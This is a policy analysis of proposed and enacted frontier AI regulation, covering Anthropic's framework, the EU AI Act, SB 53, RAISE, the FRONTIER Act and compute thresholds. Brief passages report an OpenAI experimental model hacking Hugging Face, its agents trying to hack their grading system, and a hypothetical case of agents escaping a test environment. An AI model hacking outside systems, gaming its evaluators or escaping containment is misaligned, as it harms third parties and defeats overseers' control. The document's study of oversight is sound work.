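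In the same month Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI regulation should follow the example of the FAA. A qualified outsider would test each model above a certain size, and the government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei says he previously favored only disclosure because nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so early rules might have missed them. The International Center for Law & Economics makes a similar case for waiting, but Amodei thinks waiting is no longer justified. However, he thinks drugs spend too long in the regulatory pipeline, typically seven or eight years, and wants the FDA to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments once the simulations work.

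*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a Third Way memo from August, proposes a system closer to drug law. An independent reviewer would assess whether each frontier model was safe to release, and a model that failed would stay off the market. The reviewer could be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that already tests models volunteered by developers, or a private body with a government licence. Sexton wants to raise CAISI's budget from $15 million to at least $100 million, still far less than the roughly $7 billion the FDA spends on all its work.

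On 6 October Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, made the same comparison on a podcast. Drug companies must convince the FDA before they sell anything, at a cost of around a billion dollars, and Hinton thinks AI companies should face at least that kind of requirement, as IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026) reports. He isn't asking for AI to stop, and 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) relays his view that regulation should work like a steering wheel as well as a brake, and that only a year or two may remain to prepare. Drug companies spend most of that billion dollars observing what happens to patients, and AI companies would first need to know what to observe.

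### Anthropic's framework

The most detailed of these proposals is the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which Anthropic, a company it would regulate, published with Amodei's essay. Its rules would cover developers that train very large models and have substantial AI revenue or research spending. They address four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

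A covered developer would publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for these dangers, and certify each year that it had complied. At least every six months, it would publish a risk report on its models, including any much riskier ones that it used only internally. It would also publish a system card, a document describing a model's tests, abilities and limits, whenever it released a model that was materially more capable in one of the four areas or had materially weaker safeguards. If someone stole a model's weights, or another critical incident occurred, the developer would have 15 days to tell the government.

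Within six months after the law is enacted, each developer would also have to hire an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, have access to the most capable models, question the company and publish a review of its conclusions. Anthropic acknowledges that there aren't yet enough organisations able to do this.

It also raises the problem of evaluator shopping, in which companies seek out the most lenient evaluator. Suppose there are five evaluators, each with an independent 20 percent chance of passing a model that it should fail. If the developer is assigned one at random, the bad model passes 20 percent of the time. If the developer can sound out all five and hire the most lenient, it passes 67 percent of the time. The framework suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random, and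 that the industry could pay them from a common fund. The common fund is meant to address the fact that even a randomly assigned evaluator has a reason not to upset developers if it depends on their fees. Sexton makes the same complaint about private reviewers working for the labs. The FAA's reliance on Boeing's own employees was a more extreme version of this conflict of interest.

Anthropic offers several options for enforcement. In the main one, a government agency could act after any of four violations:

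1. The developer hasn't completed and published the required system cards, risk reports or evaluations.
2. The evaluator wasn't independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator didn't have enough time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found that its models, as released, pose a significant risk of catastrophe in one of the four areas, even with the safeguards working.

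The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To keep the agency from abusing these powers, the law could require it to seek these remedies in court and forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk.

The framework is much weaker than FAA certification. An airliner can't fly without a certificate, but a developer under the framework could release a model the same day it published the system card. If the company and its evaluator both judged the model safe, the agency would have no grounds to intervene, even if government scientists disagreed. Limiting the agency's discretion responds to fears of political interference, but it makes safety depend almost entirely on the evaluators, most of which don't exist yet.

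Anthropic could both lose and gain from the framework. It is asking for penalties that would grow with its own revenue. But it can afford reports and evaluators more easily than a rival that has just crossed the size threshold, and it already publishes much of what the framework would require. The list of duties also leaves out the proposals that would hurt Anthropic most, such as making it wait for a government decision before each release.

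### What a delay costs

Opponents of approval think waiting is dangerous. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay in the newsletter Out of Control, gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that reached American patients three years after European ones. The FDA did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until the 1970s. The essay cites estimates that attribute thousands of deaths a year to this and similar delays. Officials are blamed when an approved drug kills people, but hardly anyone notices the patients who die waiting, so officials lean towards caution. The essay adds that drugs take 10 to 15 years from discovery to registration, while an AI model may last only 10 to 15 months.

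Castro also argues that delaying a model would delay its use in diagnosis, drug research, fraud detection and many other areas at once, because a model, unlike a pill, has no single intended use. He argues that American companies would carry the burden while foreign developers kept publishing open-weight models. He would rather increase CAISI's funding and repair insecure computer systems, which criminals were exploiting long before Mythos.

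Some tests of a model could be much faster than drug trials, which take years largely because bodies respond slowly. A model can answer a million test questions in a day, so a test for dangerous knowledge of biology might take only weeks. Some diffuse harms would take longer to test for. To find out whether a chatbot makes lonely teenagers more dependent, researchers would have to follow real users for months, and by then the model might be obsolete. Approval would therefore fit short product cycles more easily if it covered only catastrophic dangers.

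Delaying a product for review also does less harm when something similar is already on sale. Patients waiting for the first beta blocker had none, while users waiting for a new model still have the old one and miss only the improvement. Suppose a new model would prevent 2,000 more deaths a year than its predecessor through better diagnoses, but has a one-in-10,000 chance of helping to cause an epidemic that kills 10 million people. A review that halved that chance would save 500 lives on average. Each month of delay would lead to about 170 deaths, so a review that took more than three months would lead to more deaths than it prevented. If the chance of the epidemic were one in 1,000, the review would save 5,000 lives on average and justify a delay of up to two and a half years. These figures are invented, and a real reviewer would have little basis for choosing between the two probabilities.

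Sexton would address delay by making decisions expire or letting officials reverse them, and by releasing models in tiers, so that people who defend hospitals or power grids get them first. Anthropic voluntarily did much the same with Mythos. Tiers would address much of the concern about cyberattacks, where a new model helps defenders as well as attackers. They would do less for a doctor or a small business that gets access last.

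Existing law already has ways to handle products with many uses. An aircraft's certificate doesn't depend on whether it will carry tourists or parcels, and doctors can prescribe an approved drug for purposes the FDA never reviewed. An AI reviewer could similarly ignore uses such as tutoring and fraud detection and consider only whether a model was too dangerous in Anthropic's four areas. But unlike the FDA, which has to consider a drug's benefits, the reviewer would then know nothing about the benefits it was delaying, which is the "invisible graveyard" that Out of Control criticizes.

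Foreign models are a gap in this approach. A government can require approval for any model sold in its territory, wherever the developer is, as it does with imported medicines, but it can't do much about a file that people download from abroad. This gap matters less the further the best downloadable models lag behind the ones under review, because a review that gains even a few months gives defenders time to prepare.

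Castro and the Out of Control essay also argue that models are closer to speech than to drugs, and that American law rarely lets officials approve speech in advance. Courts haven't settled whether this applies to AI models. The objection is much stronger against a reviewer who can judge a model's political answers than against one who tests whether it can design a pathogen. That is a good reason for the statute to list the dangers reviewers test for.

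### One model, six updates

Suppose a company releases an update to its chatbot every four weeks. Under drug law, a new molecule needs a new application. The maker of an approved drug needs permission in advance for major changes, gives notice of moderate ones and lists minor ones in an annual report. It can strengthen a safety warning at once, while the FDA reviews the change. Under aircraft law, a maker can approve minor changes itself, using procedures the FAA has accepted. Major changes need FAA approval, and an extensive enough redesign needs a new type certificate. The table applies these rules as literally as possible, treating a model's weights as the molecule.

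| Week | Update | Drug rule | Aircraft rule | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Slight retraining for a friendlier tone | New application | Company approves it | Nothing |
| 8 | A filter that warns warfarin patients about ibuprofen | Immediate, with review afterwards | Company approves it | Nothing |
| 12 | The same model can now browse the web and send email | Approval first, with new trials | Approval first | New system card if it is now materially better at, for example, hacking |
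| 16 | Looser limits on biology questions, after complaints from researchers | Approval first | Approval first | New system card |
| 20 | A smaller, cheaper copy | New application | Approval first, reusing earlier evidence | Nothing, if it is no more capable and equally well guarded |
| 24 | A new model that is much better at finding security flaws | New application | New type certificate | New system card |

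The drug rule would hold up five of the six updates, including the friendlier tone. If each review took the ten months that the FDA typically allows for a standard application, the company would have ten more updates ready, each built on a version not yet approved, before it got a decision on the first. A sensible legislature would treat light retraining as a change in manufacturing and require only notice. But it would have to define "light", and retraining a model for one purpose can change its behavior elsewhere.

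The aircraft rule handles the list better. It lets the first two updates through and stops the four that change what the model can do, how well its safeguards work or which model customers get. But somebody has to sort minor changes from major ones, and under the FAA's system the manufacturer often does this. The software that brought down two 737 MAX aircraft was approved as part of a larger change to a familiar design. Giving a chatbot a web browser might also look like a minor addition to a model that had already passed its tests.

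Anthropic's rule doesn't stop anything in advance, but it requires paperwork in the right places. The week-16 update is the best example, because the model hasn't changed and a rule about new models would miss it. The rule's weakness is that it tests whether a model is materially more capable than those its developer has already released, so a series of small improvements might never trigger a new system card. Twelve updates that each raise a model's score on a hacking test by 3 percent would raise it by 43 percent in total. Measuring each update against the last model that had a full system card would fix most of this problem. The six-monthly risk report must discuss material changes since the previous one, so it would also catch some of the drift, but by then the public could have been using the stronger model for months.

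## Laws and bills that mix the templates

AI laws so far combine parts of several templates. The European Union's AI Act, the broadest such law in force, began as a product-safety law for particular uses of AI. After ChatGPT appeared, negotiators added a chapter on general-purpose models that is closer to the rules for chemical sites. California and New York rely mainly on disclosure, while the bills now before the US Congress range from compulsory access for government testers to a licence for each model.

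### The EU's two sets of rules

The original part of the AI Act covers high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers and grading exams, and works much like the rules behind the CE mark. A software firm that builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model must analyze the tool's risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs, let a person overrule the results, and test the tool's accuracy. For most of the listed uses, the firm then assesses its own work, and national authorities can step in later, as they do with toys and machinery. An employer that sets up an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants may take on the same duties, because the Act treats whoever gives a general system a high-risk purpose as its provider. This partly answers the complaint that product rules need an intended use and general-purpose models have none, since the duties begin when somebody chooses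 a use.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet because they depend on technical standards that the European standards bodies didn't finish in time. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety checks. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment also banned AI apps that make fake nude images of people, effective 2 December 2026.

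The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. Every developer must document its model, tell firms that build on it what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. Most open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", have extra duties whether or not the models are open. They must test the models, including by trying to break their safeguards, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and protect the weights from theft.

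A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. A company that signs it writes a safety framework and sends the AI Office a risk report by the time it releases a model. The company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as stolen weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Most leading developers signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so each has to show in some other way that it meets the rest of its duties. As under the Seveso rules, the company files its analysis but doesn't have to wait for approval.

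The Commission has been able to enforce this chapter since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if they don't settle the matter, evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, with access through an API or to the source code. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer that ignores such a demand up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $24 billion in annual revenue could owe $720 million.

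The Commission doesn't appear to have restricted or recalled any model so far. It has had these powers for only four months, and the steps before a recall take time, so this is weak evidence about how willing it is to use them.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, concludes in *Toward a Federal Framework* that the EU rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any current state law. But the EU rules still have a gap where product-safety law ought to be strongest. If a chatbot tells 200 warfarin patients a year to take ibuprofen, that doesn't count as a listed high-risk use unless its maker sells it for medical purposes. Two hundred bad answers are also probably too few to count as a systemic risk, so the patients would have to rely on the new liability directive.

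### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026, and its main duties fall on large developers of frontier models. Each must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on every new model by the time of release. About every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, an amount the company with 100 million subscribers would take in about every 22 minutes. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

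SB 53's definition of a critical incident excludes much of what went wrong in 2026. A theft of weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's experimental model hacked Hugging Face for days in July, so the incident would count only if the model had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. One could argue that it did, since the agents also tried to hack the system grading them, but a company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report.

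New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its duties are similar to those in California's law, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies. CSIS notes that RAISE, unlike California's law, doesn't protect whistleblowers.

Neither California nor New York requires developers to get permission for anything, and neither sends inspectors. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and none of the newer state bills that CSIS compared contains such a rule. Drafts of both SB 53 and RAISE required outside evaluation, according to CSIS, but the final laws only make developers disclose whether they used it. CSIS thinks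 the laws passed because they mirror what companies already do. Illinois lawmakers, however, approved a bill in 2026, S.B. 315, that requires outside audits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force, acting without a statute, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

The state laws don't require audits, so they mostly hold companies to their own promises. SB 53 makes a developer's published framework binding, so a developer can reduce its obligations by promising less. Developers must publicly explain any significant change to their framework, which makes it harder to weaken one unnoticed. But no official can reject a weak framework. American rules for chemical sites are similar, except that the EPA defines a worst case that every site must analyze, while SB 53 lets each developer choose its own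 thresholds.

### The FRONTIER Act

OpenAI supported licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS, but Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. The most detailed bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

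The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers into three tiers. All of them would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Unlike California's definition, the bill's definition of an incident doesn't require an injury, so any loss of control or theft of weights would count, including during internal use.

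Larger developers would also have to publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they follow it, and register. As with a licence, they couldn't train or run a frontier model without a current registration statement on file. But the bill gives officials no grounds for refusing the statement, which lists little more than names, addresses and owners.

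The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government. It would see unredacted records, question staff, and report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months. It would judge whether the company's promises were good enough, which the state laws do not address, while an auditor checks whether the company kept them. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, much like the FDA's test for a medicine. The reviewers in Anthropic's framework would consider only the danger.

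If a verifier found a problem, the developer would have 14 days to describe how it meant to fix it, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether the plan was adequate. The finding by itself wouldn't stop the developer from doing anything. Under the July text, a developer would face fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, refusing it access or not answering its report. The text contains no fine for failing to reduce the risk, although later regulations could require corrective action.

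The developer would also choose the verifier, so it could look for a lenient one. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had passed turned out to be unacceptably risky. Victims of a disaster couldn't sue the verifier for careless work, because the FRONTIER Act makes it immune except for wilful misconduct. The risk of losing its licence would therefore be its main reason to be careful. Ball's plan for private governance would instead shield certified developers, who would still face ordinary lawsuits under the FRONTIER Act.

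#### The power to halt a model

The strongest power in the July text is an emergency order, with which the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's training, internal use or release if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". For example, if a verifier finds on 1 March that a company's agents can escape their test environment and attack outside computers, and judges the risk imminent, the verifier must tell the Secretary by 4 March. If the Secretary issues a provisional order the next day, the company has to stop at once. The company has until 15 March to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must then rule by 14 April. At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The provisional order lapses unless a final order follows by 19 April. The final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding.

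The order would also cover altered copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not continue with a near-duplicate. Anyone bound by the order who violated it could be fined up to $10 million a day, about 15 percent of the daily revenue of the company with 100 million subscribers, and wilful violators could go to prison.

The order of events resembles nuclear regulation in that the company stops first and argues afterwards, whereas the CPSC has to hold a hearing before it can order a recall. The government still bears the burden of proof, as in product law. A court could overturn a final order, but before then it could review a provisional order only if the company challenged the law itself as unconstitutional.

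The July text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, this covers a present risk of a disaster that is years away, which would avoid the CPSC's difficulty in treating a remote danger as imminent. But the bill also tells verifiers to refer an unacceptable risk only if it is also imminent, so its sponsors probably meant the word to exclude some unacceptable risks. If so, a developer whose risk was unacceptable but not imminent could carry on.

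#### From one bill to two

The July text gives most of this work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the definitions creates the job. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules on frameworks, on verifiers and on what counts as a substantial change to a model. The only fees in the bill would cover the cost of registration. An agency with so little support in the bill might be slow to license verifiers, and that would delay the requirement for the largest developers to have one, which starts a year after the first licence.

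In late August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pushing for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act and for new language on containing models after the Hugging Face incident (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

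Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November. The July text would have stopped states from imposing their own rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports, displacing much of SB 53 and RAISE. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, Hashim and colleagues report. Obernolte isn't formally a sponsor of the new version, although Trahan says they are still talking. Dropping the override of state rules removed the part most valuable to companies that want one national rule, and Republican support may now be harder to win.

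### Access, testing and approval

Other bills focus on the weeks before release. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Secure AI Act, S.5061, in July. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a covered model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The NSA would test the model and offer guidance, but the developer could ignore the guidance and wouldn't have to delay release until the tests finished. The 1938 drug law also set a waiting period, but it let officials object. Under Warner's bill, a company could sell a model days after learning that it was very good at designing malware.

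The bill would still give the government information that developers now provide only voluntarily, including under the June executive order. Three weeks might be enough to repair some of the systems a new model could break into. But the minimum fine for refusing access is $100,000 a day, which the example company earns in about two minutes. The law firm King & Spalding thinks Warner's bills are unlikely to pass in their current form before this Congress ends.

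The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would require developers to let the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, test their advanced AI systems. A developer that refused to take part or hand over information couldn't release its system, and would be fined at least $1 million a day if it did. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer would only have to take the tests. The department would then have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with options that could go as far as nationalisation. The bill follows Carpenter and Ezell's advice to learn before regulating, but doesn't say what officials should do if an early test goes badly. The Senate hasn't voted on it.

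Two stricter proposals appeared around the beginning of December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and licensed private verifiers would do the assessment. It comes closest to drug law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, draws on more kinds of regulation. Hashim and colleagues, who call it the strongest of the new bills, say it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties, such as breaking into another company's computers.

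The SAFE draft would go beyond all the older templates by letting CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require a specified level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Amodei's speed limit and his plan to moderate the industry's pace have a similar aim.

Most of the SAFE draft would take effect 18 months after enactment, but the power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately. If Congress passed it in June 2027, routine testing wouldn't begin until December 2028, and by then developers would probably have replaced every model now on sale.

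Senate negotiators were working on another combination in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes their draft as including a duty of care for AI companies, which belongs to liability law, along with a power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced in the next one.

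### Where each part comes from

The table gives the closest template for each part in brackets. "Chemical plant" means the lighter rules for chemical sites, and "nuclear plant" means a full licence with resident inspectors. The FRONTIER Act row is based on the July text.

| Law or bill | Who must show what | Who checks | What the enforcer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (from December 2027) | The maker shows that the system meets set requirements (product safety) | Usually the maker, sometimes a notified body (product safety) | Order a withdrawal or recall; impose fines (product safety) |
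| EU AI Act, most capable models (in force) | The developer assesses and reduces risks; the Commission must justify going further (chemical plant) | The developer, and the Commission if it has doubts (chemical plant) | Require a restriction, withdrawal or recall; impose fines (product safety) |
| SB 53 (in force) | The developer publishes a plan; the state must prove a breach (chemical plant) | Nobody routinely, though staff can report dangers (no close template) | Sue for up to $1 million per violation (product safety) |
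| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer publishes a plan; the state must prove a breach (chemical plant) | A state office that oversees developers (chemical plant) | Sue for up to $3 million per repeat violation (product safety) |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill; revised in November) | The developer answers findings on benefit and risk (pre-sale approval); the government must justify a halt (product safety) | A licensed private verifier (product safety, like a notified body) | Halt training, internal use or release, then hold a hearing (nuclear plant) |
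| Secure AI Act (Senate bill) | The developer hands over the model and need not show that it is safe (pre-sale approval without the veto) | The NSA (pre-sale approval) | Fine developers that refuse access (product safety) |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (Senate bill) | The developer takes part in tests with no pass mark (pre-sale approval without the veto) | The Energy Department (pre-sale approval) | Keep developers that refuse testing off the market; impose fines (pre-sale approval) |
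| MONITOR Act (Senate bill) | The developer shows that the model deserves approval (pre-sale approval) | Licensed private verifiers (product safety, like a notified body) | Refuse approval (pre-sale approval) |
| SAFE AI Act (House discussion draft) | The developer meets government safety standards (product safety) | Government evaluators inside the company (nuclear plant) | Block a release (pre-sale approval); limit the growth of capabilities (no close template); victims can also sue (liability) |

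## What should switch the rules on

Lawmakers have considered five main triggers for AI rules: sale to consumers, training compute, performance on capability tests, number of users and size of the developer. A model may meet one trigger but fall far short of another.

### Selling to the public

Consumer-product law has the simplest trigger, because it covers anyone who makes or sells the product. For chatbots, it would cover a firm with ten employees as well as OpenAI, and neither would have to calculate anything to know it was covered. But this trigger doesn't separate dangerous chatbots from harmless ones, so the regulator depends on complaints to learn which products need attention. It also misses any model that a developer uses only internally.

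A law can instead cover particular uses, as the EU's does with hiring and credit scoring. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that such rules can apply much more widely than intended. They cite H.B. 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that never became law. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments from businesses whose AI could materially affect a person's access to things like jobs, credit or insurance. A company that advertised a vacancy on social media could plausibly have needed an assessment, because an algorithm would have chosen who saw the advert.

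Most of this trouble came from the bill's broad definition of a decision, and a law can avoid it by naming the product it covers. California's S.B. 243, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who offers Californians a companion chatbot, meaning one that can meet a person's social needs. It applies regardless of the size of the company or the model.

### Counting arithmetic

Laws aimed at preventing catastrophe mostly use training compute as the trigger. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP, and this summer's Digital Omnibus did not change that threshold, as the European Commission's *Article 51* shows. American laws and bills mostly use 10^26, a figure from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI that states kept after Trump revoked the order.

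The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to estimate training compute. For an ordinary language model, a developer multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore took about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold of 10^25. A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed would reach the threshold in about 23 days.

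Compute is a convenient trigger because it can be estimated before training, whereas a model can't be tested until it exists. A company has to reserve its chips in advance, so it usually knows before training starts whether it will cross the threshold. Once it knows that it will, it has two weeks to notify the Commission.

A model that crosses the EU line is only presumed to be among the most advanced. The developer can contest this but must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't rebut the presumption by pointing to good safeguards, because the Commission holds that a model still poses the risk its safeguards are meant to reduce. The Commission can also designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

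Few models are known to exceed the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that about fifteen models had been trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and only three with more: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. None of the three is still among the most capable models. Some of the newest models may be far over the threshold, but outsiders can't confirm this because companies seldom publish their training compute.

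The EU has the opposite problem, because its threshold may soon cover too many models. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold because tens of models would probably pass it within months. A review was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). If the threshold doesn't change, the AI Office could spend much of its time on models well behind the frontier or on developers' requests for exemption.

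#### Small models under the line

A compute threshold can also miss a capable model. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A few months later o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

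Models of this kind do better the longer they work on a question, so a customer who pays for more computing time gets a more capable system from the same weights. A threshold based on the amount of training doesn't account for this difference. Companies can also run hundreds of small models together on one task, and such a group isn't obviously safer than one large model just because each small model took less training.

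Developers often make small models by distillation, training them on a larger model's answers. The Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model. Suppose a small model has 20 billion parameters and is trained on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If a trillion of those tokens are answers from a model with a trillion parameters, producing them adds about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is less than half the EU threshold and under a twentieth of the American one, although the small model may have acquired much of the larger model's knowledge.

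State lawmakers have tried to close this gap. An early version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computing, but the final law doesn't mention them. CSIS thinks legislators saw that other techniques could also produce small, powerful models. A pending Michigan bill covers a model made with any technique if its computing cost more than $5 million and its developer has recently spent more than $100 million on models in total. But whether a model meets a cost threshold can depend on when its computing is priced. The small model in the example needs about 2.5 million hours on an H100 chip, which comes to just under $5 million at $2 an hour and just over $6 million at $2.50, so the law could cover the same model one month and not the next.

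#### What counts as training

People could also disagree about which computation counts toward the total. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP on the main training run, 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and 3 × 10^25 to generate practice problems with an older model. The Commission counts the computation used for privately generated training data, even for samples the developer throws away, so its total is 1.2 × 10^26. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists the original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", but doesn't mention generating data. The developer could argue that its total is 9 × 10^25 and that the law therefore doesn't apply.

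The Commission doesn't count publicly accessible generated data, since it is hard to tell apart from other public text. At a tenth of the scale, the same developer would be 20 percent over the EU line if it kept its practice problems private and 10 percent under if it published them. The Commission also accepts estimates within 30 percent of the true figure, so a model reported at 8 × 10^24 could have crossed the line.

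Ball and Ramakrishnan list harder cases. If a model keeps learning after release, regulators would have to decide whether every conversation counts as training. If a covered model invents a better training method and its developer uses it to train a new model cheaply, regulators would have to decide whether the new model is covered too. Each question has a workable answer, but states could choose different ones, and companies near the threshold would have a reason to prefer the answer that gave the lower count.

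The compute a dangerous ability requires probably won't stay the same either. If better methods cut it by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 10^25 in two years and less than 4 × 10^24 in three. Anthropic concedes this and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. That would help if the law came to cover too many models, but not if dangerous models came to need less compute.

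### Testing ability and counting users

A trigger based on tests would measure the danger directly. The AI Act already has one in principle, because it classifies a model as posing systemic risk if the model has "high-impact capabilities", whatever its training compute. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This threshold rises as the most advanced models improve, which is a problem for concentrated hazards. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen doesn't become safer when a better model comes out.

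In practice, the compute threshold will probably determine whether the rules apply in most cases. Caputo (2025) predicts this in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* because the threshold is the only clear cutoff in the legal article. The Commission can add benchmarks, but it would have to choose the tests, set a passing score and decide who must take them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's more basic objection to ability as a trigger is that a company has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings it under a strict law. This matters because the public depends heavily on companies' own research to learn what these models can do. Some dangers might also appear during training, when ability is hardest to measure. Still, they don't rule out regulating models that clearly show a highly dangerous ability, if lawmakers draft the law cautiously.

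The number of users is easier to measure, at least for hosted models. Under an annex to the AI Act, the Commission must consider a model's registered users when deciding whether to designate it. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there. Reaching that number counts towards designation but doesn't trigger the extra duties by itself. The European Commission's *Recital 111* also allows future thresholds to take account of how many people a model may affect. The EU's research centre studied reach as a criterion in 2025, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025), but LexisNexis reports that the Commission has given further work on the systemic-risk criteria low priority for 2026.

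The number of users is a good guide to how much diffuse harm a model could do. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000, two million users means about 200 victims, while 5,000 users probably means none or one. User numbers are a much weaker guide to concentrated hazards, because someone planning an attack will choose whichever model is most useful, however few people use it. A regulator also can't count the users of an open-weight model.

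### Supervising the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on the company. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one, though they regard the amount as adjustable.

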